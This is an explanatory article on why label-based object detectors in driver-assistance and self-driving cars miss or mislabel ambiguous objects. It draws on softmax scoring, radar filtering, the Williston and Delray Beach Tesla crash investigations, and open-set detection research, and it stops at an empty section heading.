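# Why label-based object detection fails on ambiguous or misidentified objects

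## From sensor reading to braking decision

An automated vehicle's object detector is software, usually a neural network, that marks where objects are in the sensor data and gives each one a label, such as car or pedestrian, and a score. Engineers choose the labels before they train the network, so the detector works with a closed set. It either gives a thing on the road one of these labels or treats it as background, the category for everything it has learned to ignore.

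A driving system is label-based to the extent that it assigns each object a single label and bases its later steps on that label. This usually works because most of what a car has to brake for looks like something in the training data. It can fail when an object resembles two categories or none. The best-known example is the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla under partial automation drove into the side of a tractor-trailer without braking.

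### Driver assistance and driverless systems

How much a detection error matters depends partly on whether a human is supposed to catch it. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the industry's six standard levels: no driving automation (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3), high (4) and full automation (5). Up to Level 2, the person behind the wheel is driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals, as PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task while it is on, though at Level 3 a person must still take over on request.

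An SAE level describes the feature in use, not the car. Tesla's Autopilot in 2016 was a Level 1 system when only adaptive cruise control was running and a Level 2 system when automatic steering was also on, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), the US road-safety regulator's closing report on its Autopilot investigation. The levels also describe what a person should be doing, even if they aren't doing it, so SAE still considers a driver who stops watching the road to be the driver.

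Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes without the driver when it predicts a collision. SAE does not count it as driving automation because it steps in only for a moment, and the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) lists it among features limited to warnings and momentary assistance. For analyzing detection errors, it belongs with driver assistance because a human is driving throughout. IIHS, the insurers' research institute, reported in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty manufacturers now put AEB on nearly all the vehicles up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

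### The sensors

In March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental self-driving equipment struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, written for the federal investigation of the crash, gives an unusually full public account of how the complete system worked. Uber intended the car to drive itself on routes it had mapped beforehand, with an operator on board to supervise. The car had ten cameras, eight radars and one lidar on the roof.

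Cameras capture colour and fine detail, so they distinguish kinds of objects better than radar or lidar, and only they can read a traffic light. A single camera does not measure distance directly, so software has to infer it. Radar measures distance by timing the echoes of radio waves, and it can also measure speed along the line of sight. Uber's radar units reached 180 metres in a 20-degree beam, or 65 metres in a 90-degree beam. Automotive radar has traditionally been poor at measuring height, so a bridge and a stopped truck can both appear as a large, stationary reflector. Lidar times laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. Uber's lidar covered the full circle to a little over 100 metres. Many cars on sale have no lidar, and the Tesla braking system that NHTSA examined used only radar and camera data.

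### Boxes, labels and scores

The detector draws a box around a patch of the image, or around a cluster of lidar points, and computes a raw score for every label it knows. Raw scores can be any number, positive or negative. Many detectors then apply a function called softmax, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total:

p(label) = e^(score of that label) / sum of e^(score) over all labels

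The detector's outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. In a hypothetical case, a dumpster is standing in a traffic lane, and the detector's only labels are vehicle, pedestrian and background.

| Label | Raw score | e^score | Softmax value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.49 |
| Vehicle | 1.8 | 6.05 | 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| Total | | 15.09 | 1.00 |

If the detector passes on only the top label, its output for this box is background, and the next step receives no object. But vehicle and pedestrian together hold 0.51, so by the detector's own values an object is slightly more likely than not to be there. The single label also omits how close the values were, because a background value of 0.49 and one of 0.99 produce the same output. Passing on all three values would give a graded output, which keeps several possibilities with their weights.

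By this point, softmax has already discarded the overall level of the raw scores. Subtracting 7 from every raw score in the table, which gives −5.0, −5.2 and −6.5, does not change the softmax values, because they depend only on the differences between scores. A box that matches every label badly can therefore have exactly the same full set of softmax values as a box that matches two labels well.

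A detector attaches a confidence score to each label. A score of 0.40 corresponds to a 40% chance of being right only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that labels with that score are correct about 40% of the time. Softmax guarantees that its output values sum to 1, but not that they are calibrated.

Then comes the threshold. A detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so engineers set a minimum confidence score and the software drops every detection below it. One common arrangement ignores the background value at this stage and keeps the best object label if it clears the bar. With a threshold of 0.3 the dumpster survives as a vehicle. With a threshold of 0.5 it vanishes. (Some detectors score each label separately instead of using softmax, and their values need not sum to 1, but the threshold does the same job.)

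### From detection to brake

Sensor fusion combines evidence from different sensors, and designers do it in different ways. Uber's software gave some tracking methods priority over others and accounted for how recent each observation was. Tesla's 2016 emergency braking was stricter. NHTSA found that the radar and camera had to agree before the car would brake by itself.

Tracking links an object's detections over time into a track, the record of its successive positions. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph) and the dumpster is 60 metres ahead. A tenth of a second later, it is 58 metres ahead. The gap has closed by exactly the distance the car covered, so the two detections together show that the dumpster is standing still, which one alone could not.

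Path prediction estimates where an object will go next, and the estimate depends heavily on the object's label. According to the NTSB, Uber's system generally gave an object labeled "vehicle" in a travel lane the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The software then generated several possible paths from the goal and the object's track. It labeled objects it could not identify "other" and gave them no goal. It assumed these objects would stay where they were and counted them as possible obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path.

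Finally, the planner compares the predicted paths with the car's own and decides whether to slow down, steer or brake. To stop from speed v within distance d, a car must decelerate at v²/2d. At 20 metres per second with 40 metres to go, that is 5 metres per second squared, which is firm braking. If the car doesn't slow for one second, 20 metres remain and it must decelerate at 10, roughly the limit for tyres on a dry road. Uber had capped its software at 7. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within that cap, the software sounded a warning and began slowing the car gradually, rather than braking at the maximum to make the impact less severe. The driverless design relied on a human operator in emergencies, much as a driver-assistance system does.

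### Three routes to the same failure

The dumpster can defeat this chain in three ways.

In a missed detection, the object is present but the system does not report it. This happens when background gets the highest score or when the vehicle score falls below the threshold. Later steps then receive no information about the object, so the planner computes a path as if the lane were open.

If the dumpster is misclassified as a vehicle, a predictor like Uber's gives it the goal of driving on with the traffic. If it is predicted to have moved out of the way by the time the car arrives, the planner finds no conflict and has no reason to brake. The dumpster's track shows that it isn't moving, which ought to correct the prediction, but whether it does depends on how much weight the software gives the track relative to the label, and on how much time is left.

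In a dismissed detection, a sensor registers an object and a later step discards it as harmless. For example, radar gets a strong echo from a dumpster, but it also constantly gets echoes from other stationary objects, such as signs, bridges, guardrails and parked cars. A filter may discard the dumpster's echo along with these.

These categories can overlap in a single event. If the system requires radar and camera to agree, it dismisses a correct radar detection when the camera misses the object. Missed and dismissed detections look the same from the roadside, since in both cases the car hits a large object without slowing. Engineers can tell them apart only from the vehicle's logs, and they need to because the repairs differ. More training images of dumpsters may fix the camera's miss, but they won't stop a filter from discarding the radar's echo.

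### Phantom braking

Designers build filters that discard echoes from solid objects to prevent phantom braking, which is braking for a hazard that is not there. A car that stops hard on a fast road for no visible cause risks being hit from behind. Truck drivers have told regulators of false activations set off by the shadow of an overpass or by guardrails on a curve, according to Land Line's *NHTSA*, a trade-press article of November 2026. It also describes a federal investigation, open since May 2023, into Freightliner trucks that braked with no obstacle ahead and in some cases came to a complete stop in the travel lane. That investigation rests on 18 complaints. Land Line's *NHTSA unveils automatic emergency braking proposal for light vehicles* gives its scope as roughly 250,000 trucks. Complaints are a poor measure of frequency, but these show the kind of failure designers fear.

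Concern about false alarms shaped both systems described above. When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back its planned braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act. Uber told NTSB that it added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. At 45 mph, the car travels about 20 metres in that second. NHTSA wrote that object classification in Tesla's cars and comparable ones aimed to avoid false-positive braking. The agency also quoted a 2011 industry research project on braking for crossing traffic, oncoming traffic, and poles and trees. The project's systems could not respond reliably in such tests, partly because, according to its report, it was difficult to balance these activations against false ones.

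A braking system can give each object ahead a hazard score and brake whenever the score exceeds a threshold. Real hazards below the threshold are misses, and harmless objects above it are false alarms. Raising the threshold never increases false alarms and never reduces misses. If the scores of hazards and harmless objects overlap, as they do for ambiguous objects, no threshold eliminates both errors.

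Harmless objects vastly outnumber real obstacles, so even a low false-alarm rate can cause many phantom stops. Suppose a car passes 10,000 signs, bridges and manhole covers for every obstacle it must brake for. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, it makes ten phantom stops for each real one. A designer who sees that result will raise the braking threshold.

Requiring two sensors to agree also reduces false alarms but increases misses. For example, a camera and a radar might each miss 10% of hazards and raise a false alarm for 1% of harmless objects, with independent errors (a generous assumption, since rain or glare can affect more than one sensor). If both must agree before the car brakes, false alarms drop to 0.01% and misses rise to 19%. If either can trigger the brakes, misses drop to 1% and false alarms rise to almost 2%.

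The solution is better evidence, which separates the two sets of scores. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms. The company had also changed other parts of the software at the same time and was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that removing the delay by itself has no drawback.

US regulation both requires automatic braking and limits false activations. The rule for light vehicles, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, defines AEB as a system that responds to vehicles, objects and road users, but its collision-avoidance tests use only pedestrian mannequins and a dummy vehicle facing the same way as the test car. In the false-activation tests, the system must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration from the driver's own braking. The test objects include a steel plate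 like those used to cover roadworks. Testers must keep the track clear of overhead signs, bridges and gantries, so the standard does not test a well-known source of radar confusion. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* reports that NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, and in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* it asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected stops.

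### Where real systems stand

Few working systems are purely label-based or purely graded. Almost every detector gives weights to several labels internally until a threshold or a top-label rule discards the alternatives. Uber's software kept one label per object but several possible paths, and an object labeled "other" could still count as an obstacle if it lay directly ahead. A planner can also keep the weights for longer and balance the 0.40 for vehicle against the harm of hitting one. Occupancy maps don't need the label for this purpose. They are grids that record how likely it is that something, of whatever kind, fills each piece of space.

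## The Williston crash and the overhead-sign explanation

At 4:36 p.m. on 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling east on US Highway 27A near Williston, Florida, when an oncoming truck turned left across its lanes. The car struck the right side of the semitrailer at 74 mph and went underneath, and the impact sheared off its roof. The driver, who was alone, died. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

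The fullest public account is NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). The driver's last recorded action came 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact, when he raised the cruise speed to 74 mph where the limit was 65 mph. For the final 1 minute 35 seconds, the cruise control detected no vehicle ahead. Neither the forward collision warning nor the automatic emergency braking activated, although the data indicated that both were switched on.

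The Tesla had time to stop before it hit the truck. The day was clear, the road was dry and straight, and NHTSA calculated that the truck should have been visible to the Tesla's driver for at least seven seconds. NTSB calculated a maximum of 10.4 seconds, measured from the crest of a hill 1,132 feet (345 metres) before the intersection. At 74 mph, or 33 metres per second, a car covers about 230 metres in seven seconds. The Tesla's cruise control could brake at up to 0.5 g, which would stop the car from that speed in about 110 metres. The truck was not across the lane for the full seven seconds, and for part of that time it could still have waited in the median, which had room for it. Even so, the cruise control could have stopped the car in time if it had started braking 3.4 seconds before the impact.

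### What the car recorded

Tesla gave investigators data on 53 variables, covering the 42 hours before the crash. No commercial tool could retrieve and interpret the data, so NTSB had to rely on Tesla's own software. NTSB found no record that the system had identified the truck, "either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object". Investigators also recovered camera images from the car's memory card, but these came from an earlier, unrelated event, so no picture from the car's camera shows the trailer.

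A missed detection would leave a log with no truck in it. A dismissed detection could leave the same log if the software discarded the radar echo before recording anything about it. The log is therefore not enough to determine which happened.

No published record shows that the system labeled the trailer a "sign". People often say that the Tesla in the Williston crash mistook a truck for a road sign, but they are treating a remark about radar filtering as if it described a classification.

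### The competing explanations

Tesla's first explanation, in June 2016, was that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the trailer's white side "against a brightly lit sky" (Boxall, 2016, *Tesla turns to radar to upgrade safety on EV autopilot*, a mailing-list post quoting a news report). Vision software relies heavily on edges, and the low contrast between a white panel and a bright sky may leave few for it to find.

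The conditions that day neither confirm this nor rule it out. NTSB placed the sun high in the sky and behind the car, and a witness who had been driving behind the truck said that glare was not a problem, so glare is unlikely to have blinded the camera. But the sun would also have lit the side of the trailer facing the car, which could have made the white trailer match the sky more closely, though nobody can measure the contrast without images.

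Soon after Tesla disclosed the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that, to avoid false braking, the radar tunes out what looks like an overhead road sign. Musk ran the company that built the car and held its data, so his remark is good evidence that such a filter existed, but weaker evidence that it caused this crash. He published no radar data with the remark, and neither federal report adopts his explanation.

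Mobileye, the Israeli company that supplied the camera's processing chip, said that emergency braking systems of the time were designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to respond to crossing vehicles. NHTSA reached much the same conclusion and gave reasons for each sensor. Mobileye's chip classified targets using a large dataset of images of the rears of vehicles, in which the side of a tractor-trailer would not be a "true" target. The radar was meant for vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was crossing its path. NHTSA also surveyed a dozen manufacturers and several major suppliers. None said that its emergency braking systems, up to model year 2016, were designed to brake for crossing traffic.

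These explanations are compatible. Low contrast would make it harder for the camera to find any object, and a dataset of vehicle rears would make it harder to classify an object that the camera did find. A radar filter could have been discarding the trailer's echo at the same time. NHTSA's account has the best support, since it rests on how manufacturers built these systems and on tests of two of them. It explains why nobody should have expected the car to brake, but it doesn't identify the step at which the system missed this truck.

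### How a trailer can resemble a sign on radar

Musk's explanation is physically plausible. Radar measures speed only along the line of sight. A car travelling at 33 metres per second closes on a fixed sign at that speed, but it closes on a car ahead doing 25 at only 8, so the software can work out that the other car is moving. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed along the beam, so the gap to it closes at about 33, as it would for a sign.

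The truck's crossing motion has a small component along the beam for parts of the truck that are off to one side. If the truck is crossing at 5 metres per second and its front is 100 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, that component is about 5 × 5/100, or 0.25 metres per second, which is less than 1% of the closing speed.

The side road at Williston met the highway at 109 degrees, not 90. On the layout that NTSB described, a truck lined up with the side road would have been moving away from the car at about a third of its own speed (the cosine of 71 degrees is 0.33). For a truck doing 5 metres per second, that is 1.6 metres per second, which a radar might well register. But a truck still turning passes through a right angle to the highway. The actual truck's speed is unknown, because someone moved the truck the day after the crash and the relevant engine data were lost.

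Radar also measures horizontal angle, so in principle it can follow an object as it moves sideways, but a long metal trailer makes this difficult. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk upgrades radar steering for Tesla* quoted Tesla as saying that, to radar, anything metallic looks like a mirror. A flat mirror's strongest echo comes from the spot that faces the radar squarely, and that spot stays where it is while the trailer moves past lengthwise. If the trailer stands at an angle, most of the signal bounces away from the car, and only parts such as the wheels, corners and frame return much. The radar may then miss the trailer altogether, so there is nothing for a filter to dismiss.

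The remaining way to tell a trailer from an overhead sign is by height. Suppose the radar is half a metre above the road, the lower edge of a sign is 4.7 metres above the radar, and the middle of a trailer's side is 2.1 metres above the radar. The table gives the angles of the sign and trailer above horizontal as a car approaches at 74 mph.

| Distance | Time left | Sign | Trailer | Difference | Deceleration needed to stop |
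|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 4.5 s | 1.8° | 0.8° | 1.0° | 3.6 m/s² |
| 100 m | 3.0 s | 2.7° | 1.2° | 1.5° | 5.5 m/s² |
| 50 m | 1.5 s | 5.4° | 2.4° | 3.0° | 10.9 m/s² |
| 30 m | 0.9 s | 8.9° | 4.0° | 4.9° | 18.2 m/s² |

At 150 metres, when gentle braking would still stop the car, the sign is only 1.8 degrees above the horizontal and one degree above the middle of the trailer. By the time that difference reaches three degrees, stopping would take more deceleration than tyres can normally provide on a dry road.

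A hypothetical radar has a beam that reaches 2.5 degrees above and below horizontal, and it can't measure height within that beam. It can distinguish a sign from a moving car by speed, and it can separate two stationary objects if they are at different distances or in clearly different directions. But it can't distinguish a sign above an empty lane from a trailer across the lane, because both produce a stationary echo straight ahead.

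The two echoes diverge as the car gets closer. The sign rises out of this beam at about 108 metres and its echo fades, while the trailer's lower edge, 0.6 metres above the radar, stays in the beam until about 14 metres. Software could therefore wait to see whether the echo fades. If it waits one second past the 108-metre mark, the car has 75 metres left and must brake at 7.3 metres per second squared to stop in time, which is possible but harsh. That leaves little time to check the echo again.

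Hills make height even less reliable. The road at Williston descended at 2.15%, or 1.2 degrees. A slope change of that size between the car and an object ahead is larger than the one-degree difference between sign and trailer at 150 metres. But the car and the truck at Williston were on roughly the same slope for the last 345 metres, so the hill probably did not add to the confusion.

### The camera-radar agreement rule

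If the radar can't distinguish a trailer from a sign, the camera has to. Tesla requires the two to agree because a camera can usually detect that a sign is above the road.

According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, the emergency braking could respond to an object in the car's path that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the radar detected it too. A trailer that the camera did not recognize as a vehicle could therefore still have triggered the brakes if the camera detected something there, the radar did not discard the echo, and the software matched the two detections.

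Any one of those conditions could have failed at Williston. If the camera did not distinguish the trailer from the sky, even a good radar echo had no camera detection to match. If the camera did detect an unclassified object, a filter for overhead structures could have removed the matching radar detection. If both sensors failed, fixing only one would not have triggered braking. Because the rule is a yes-or-no test, weak evidence from each sensor could not add up to a reason to brake. A numerical alternative is worked through in a later section.

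### Track tests with crossing cars

NHTSA had a 2015 Tesla Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 tested on a track in Ohio between July and September 2016. Forkenbrock, Snyder and colleagues (2017) ran two kinds of crossing test, reported in *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300*. In one, an oncoming target turned left across the test car's path, as the truck had at Williston. In the other, the target came from the left and drove straight across. The test cars travelled at 15 to 35 mph, and the target started at 15 or 25 mph.

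Neither car braked automatically in any crossing test, and every run the testers had timed to end in a collision did. The Tesla gave no warnings, while the Mercedes gave four, all for targets driving straight across. One came 23 milliseconds before impact. The other three came at 35 mph with 0.74 to 0.87 seconds left, when the car was less than 14 metres from the target.

The Mercedes had three radars and a stereo camera, while the Tesla had one radar and a single camera. The Mercedes still didn't brake, which suggests that the failure came from what manufacturers had designed their systems to do, and that more sensors alone would not have prevented it. The Mercedes owner's manual stated that its emergency braking did not react to crossing traffic.

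These tests provide little evidence about trailers. The crossing target was a foam car about the size of a Smart ForTwo, low to the ground and far shorter than a truck. The testers also ran each combination of speeds and settings only once. The results support NHTSA's finding about crossing traffic in general, but they can't test the overhead-sign explanation, because a small car doesn't look like an overhead sign.

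The rear-end tests are more useful for that. Both cars avoided a stationary dummy car in every run, at speeds up to 25 mph, so the Tesla was not discarding every echo from a stationary object. The obvious explanation is that it kept the dummy car's echo because the camera recognized the rear of a vehicle. If so, a filter like the one Musk described would have been most dangerous when the camera could not confirm the object ahead.

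Another group of three runs is relevant to Tesla's explanation about the sky. In each run, the Tesla followed a dummy car at 25 mph without cruise control, the dummy braked, and the Tesla hit it. Forkenbrock and colleagues recorded automatic braking by the Tesla in only one run. The dummy cast a shadow on its passenger side only in the two runs without automatic braking. Three runs are too few to show that the shadow caused the failures, but the pattern would fit a camera whose output depended on the light.

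### Tesla's September 2016 radar update

Four months after the crash, Tesla announced that it would stop requiring the camera to confirm what the radar detected. *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company post of 11 September, explained that the radar had been in Tesla's cars since October 2014 only as a supplement to the camera. The company now believed that the radar could serve as a primary control sensor. The news site Electrek described the radar as becoming a separate channel from image processing. Musk told journalists that better signal processing would allow the car to brake on radar alone, according to The Drive's *Drive Wire for September 12, 2016* (2016).

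But if radar could trigger braking without the camera's confirmation, the car would again risk braking needlessly for signs and bridges. Tesla's answer was a "geocoded whitelist", a list of places where stationary objects had proved harmless. GoAuto's *Tesla revamps Autopilot system* quoted the company on how the list would grow. Each car's computer would silently compare when it would have braked with what the driver actually did, and send the result to Tesla. If several cars drove safely past the same radar object, with Autopilot on or off, Tesla would add that object to the list.

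This is a clever solution because the radar doesn't need to measure the height of a sign if a hundred cars have already passed under it. A trailer across the road should not be on the list, because it wasn't there when earlier cars drove through. No label is necessary, since the list records where an object is and whether cars got past it.

The list may be empty, however, on a road that few Teslas use, and a new sign starts without an entry. If a truck stops directly under a listed bridge, its echo comes from almost the same place as the bridge's, and the software has to tell them apart. Tesla also acknowledged that people appear partly translucent to radar and that radar has trouble with wood and painted plastic, so braking on radar alone helps most with large metal objects.

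Before Tesla released the update, Musk claimed that it would dramatically reduce the number and severity of crashes (Fowler, 2016, *Tesla says it's improving Autopilot by boosting radar*). According to the NTSB, Tesla released it across its fleet on 23 September. The NTSB's account describes changes to the driver warnings but does not evaluate the radar. The crossing tests in Ohio used the older software, version 7.1, so they don't show whether the new version would have braked for a crossing vehicle.

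### Delray Beach, March 2019

Nearly three years after the Williston crash, another Tesla hit a crossing semitrailer in Florida. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the crash, which happened in Delray Beach at 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019. A Model 3 was travelling south on US Highway 441 at 69 mph, in a 55 mph zone, when a truck pulled out of a farm's driveway and crossed in front of it at about 11 mph. The car went under the trailer without braking and lost its roof, and its driver died. He had switched on the cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and the automatic steering 9.9 seconds before it.

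The crash happened on an unlit stretch of road four minutes before civil twilight, the period of usable natural light before sunrise, so a bright sky can't explain it. The trailer had side marker lights and reflective tape along its lower edge.

Tesla told NTSB that the car's vision system did not consistently detect and track the truck as an object or threat, and that the vision system and the radar never matched on an object. This car's emergency braking still required the two to agree. Tesla also said that the system was not designed to respond to crossing traffic or to prevent crashes at high speeds. Tesla had announced in 2016 that radar would no longer need the camera's confirmation, and NTSB did not explain how the agreement rule fitted with that announcement.

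Tesla's wording implies that the vision system detected the truck some of the time. An intermittent detection is hard to match with a radar echo because the two have to coincide. Tesla's account doesn't specify what the radar registered, so the radar may have missed the trailer, filtered it out, or placed it somewhere that didn't fit the camera's estimate.

The truck had been blocking the car's path for roughly 2.6 seconds when the car hit it. The truck was 68.4 feet long and the car struck it just behind the middle of its 53-foot trailer, so about 42 feet of truck had already crossed the car's line at 11 mph. The car was about 80 metres away when the truck began blocking its path, and could have stopped in time by braking at around 6 metres per second squared if the brakes had acted at once. A system that ignored the truck until it was directly in front would therefore still have had a narrow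 chance of avoiding the crash.

The Delray Beach crash strengthens the design explanation. The car was newer and had three forward-facing cameras, and the light was entirely different. Yet both crashes involved a high trailer crossing the road, a braking system built for rear-end collisions, and a rule that the camera and the radar must agree. The filter explanation requires the truck to have had almost no speed along the radar beam, which fits a truck crossing at 11 mph almost perpendicular to the car's path. But no published data show what the filter did, so Delray Beach doesn't prove that a sign filter acted in either crash.

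### The probable causes

The NTSB did not name the failure to detect the truck as a probable cause of the Williston crash. It included the collision warning and emergency braking systems among the factors that had not affected the crash, because Tesla had not designed them to identify a crossing truck. For the same reason, NHTSA found no defect in the systems' design or performance, although it added that closing its investigation did not rule out a defect.

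NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Williston crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. The Tesla driver had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and during those 37 minutes the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. NTSB listed Autopilot's operational design as a contributing factor because it let him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla advised against. For example, according to the manual, automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps and no cross traffic, but drivers could turn it on wherever the software detected adequate lane markings.

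NTSB again attributed the Delray Beach crash to the truck driver's failure to yield and the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on Autopilot. This time it also explicitly listed a contributing factor: Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for. That stretch of highway had 34 intersecting roads and driveways within five miles. In another investigation, Tesla had argued that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where to use them.

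NTSB also listed a failure by NHTSA as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash. After Williston, NTSB had recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that manufacturers restrict these systems to suitable conditions. NHTSA had replied that it had no current plans to do so and would act if it identified a defect trend or an incident in which a system did not perform as designed.

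## Why detectors give wrong labels or none

The camera chip in the Williston Tesla classified vehicles using images of their rears, but the truck was side-on to the car. Other objects may have no label in the closed set, or may have one but appear at an angle, in a place or in lighting that the training images did not include. The confidence score should fall in such cases to signal a possible error to later steps, but it often stays high. Researchers have tested each of these causes, nearly always on publicly available detectors rather than the software in cars on sale.

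### Objects with no label

Before engineers train a detector, people draw boxes around objects in thousands of images and give each box a label from the list. Two standard image collections, PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO, have 20 and 80 labels. Their images also contain many things that nobody boxed, and training penalizes the detector for reporting an object there. Joseph, Khan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Open World Object Detection* that the detector therefore explicitly learns to treat many unknown kinds of object as background. For example, if the training images contained unboxed dumpsters, the detector has learned to ignore them.

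That training covers only the unlabeled objects that happened to be in the images. The world contains an unlimited number of other kinds, and Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection* that it is unrealistic to expect a detector to reject objects it has never had examples of. They illustrated this with Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both trained on the 20 PASCAL VOC labels. The test images contained elephants, clocks, scissors or wrenches, which are not among those labels. Faster R-CNN reported a cow with a score of 0.96 and a horse with 0.93, and RetinaNet reported a cow with 0.77. Similarly, Han, Ren and colleagues (2022) show Faster R-CNN labeling a zebra as a horse with high confidence in *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection*.

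How a detector handles background also affects these errors. Faster R-CNN treats background as one more label, which competes with the others under softmax, so a high background value could in principle be used to reject a weak "cow". Dhamija and colleagues note that such detectors ignore the background value when they report objects, because it can exceed the correct label's value even for objects on the list. This allowed the dumpster in the earlier example to be reported as a vehicle at a threshold of 0.3.

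RetinaNet has no background label. It scores each label separately, and an unknown object should get a low score for all of them. But training only sets the boundary between cows and the other things in the training images. It doesn't limit which other inputs count as "cow", so an elephant can get a high score for that label.

Detectors in the YOLO family also estimate whether a box contains any object. YOLO's designers meant this "objectness" score as the probability that a known object is present, but Dhamija and colleagues found that it was also high for many unknown objects. A driving system could use the score to detect that something is there, but a standard YOLO detector still has to give the object one of its known labels.

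A forced label is harmless if the car brakes anyway, but it can be dangerous. *Detecting What Matters* (Taha, Ahmed et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that mistakes a heavy metal object in the middle of the lane for trash and drives into it.

Whether a detector mislabels an unknown object or ignores it depends partly on how much the object resembles something on its list of labels. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, tested this with Faster R-CNN and two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. They trained one set of detectors on PASCAL VOC and another on BDD100K, a large collection of driving images. They then collected test images of unknown objects and checked by hand that none contained an object from the training list. For the PASCAL VOC detectors, "near" objects resembled something on the list, as a fox does a dog or a bed does a couch, and "far" objects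 did not. For the driving detectors, all the unknown objects were "farther" still.

Montoya and colleagues also added methods that examine each box a detector reports and flag it as unknown if it looks unusual. These methods correctly flagged about 14% of the near objects. In the farther group, methods that used the detector's final outputs correctly flagged about 3%, and those that used its internal activity about 9%. The detectors drew no box around most of the remaining objects. Near objects more often got a known label, while farther ones more often got no box.

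The 3% figure comes from general photographs, in which both the objects and their surroundings were unlike what the driving detectors were trained on, so it does not describe unknown objects on roads. The results also depend on the confidence threshold, because a method that examines reported boxes can't recover a box that the threshold has removed. A lower threshold would leave more candidates but also produce more false alarms.

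An older way of testing hid many of these omissions because it measured how well a method could pick out wrong boxes among those a detector reported. An object with no box did not count against the method, so it could score well for flagging a wrongly reported car even if the detector missed a camel in the same picture. On one set of test images, a Faster R-CNN trained on driving images reported nothing in 59% of the pictures.

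### Rare objects on real roads

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a test from real driving images. They searched three public collections for objects that a car might hit and that were either outside the usual categories or unusual examples of them. The test has 1,500 scenes and 5,937 objects in 34 categories, including dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers. More than 90% of the objects were outside the usual categories.

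The measure was average recall. Recall is the share of the objects present that a detector finds, and an object counts as found only if the detector's box overlaps the true box by at least a set amount. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average recall is the mean recall over a range of overlap requirements, from 0.5 to nearly exact. Li and colleagues ignored labels when they scored the full set of CODA objects, so a cone reported as a pedestrian counted as found. Low values in the two CODA columns therefore reflect missing or badly placed boxes rather than wrong labels.

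| Detector | Training images | Average recall on ordinary test images | Average recall on CODA | CODA recall at 0.5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | BDD100K | 40.4% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| RetinaNet | SODA10M | 50.7% | 11.9% | 25.2% |
| Cascade R-CNN | SODA10M | 51.6% | 8.3% | 15.5% |
| Sparse R-CNN | Waymo | 49.8% | 10.1% | 19.6% |

The best average recall of any detector was 12.8%, but this figure is low partly because the measure requires accurately placed boxes. At 0.5 overlap, the best detector found about a quarter of the objects. A car could brake for an obstacle using an even rougher box. On the part of CODA from KITTI, Faster R-CNN found 8.3% of large objects at 0.5 overlap and 28.8% at 0.3, so it often detected something near the object without outlining it well.

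The test also makes the detectors look better than they would in a car. RetinaNet trained on SODA10M produced an average of 86 boxes per image, many more than there are objects that matter to a driver. When Li and colleagues allowed only ten boxes per image, no detector's average recall on CODA exceeded 5.7%. A driving system that keeps only high-scoring boxes would lose many of the detections in the table.

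CODA measures how well detectors perform on rare cases, not how often those cases occur, so none of these values is the chance that a car will miss an obstacle. Most of the scenes come from a collection of a million, of which Li and colleagues kept about 0.1%. They used a detector to recognize common objects and set those aside, so the remaining objects were selected to be hard.

The sensor data contained the objects. Li and colleagues' search method grouped lidar points into clusters, then removed common objects and any clusters that fell on background such as buildings or vegetation. When they tested this method as a detector on the KITTI part, it found 44.9% of large objects at 0.5 overlap, over five times Faster R-CNN's share. The comparison was uneven because the method used lidar and the camera detectors did not, but the result shows that a system can locate many of these objects without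 a label for them.

Detectors can miss unlisted objects even when they don't have to label them. The first of Faster R-CNN's two stages proposes regions that may contain an object, without naming it. When Li and colleagues tested this stage alone, its average recall on CODA was between 7% and 11%, depending on the training images. The stage had learned what counts as an object from boxes around listed objects, so the closed set had already shaped its proposals.

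### Familiar objects at unfamiliar angles

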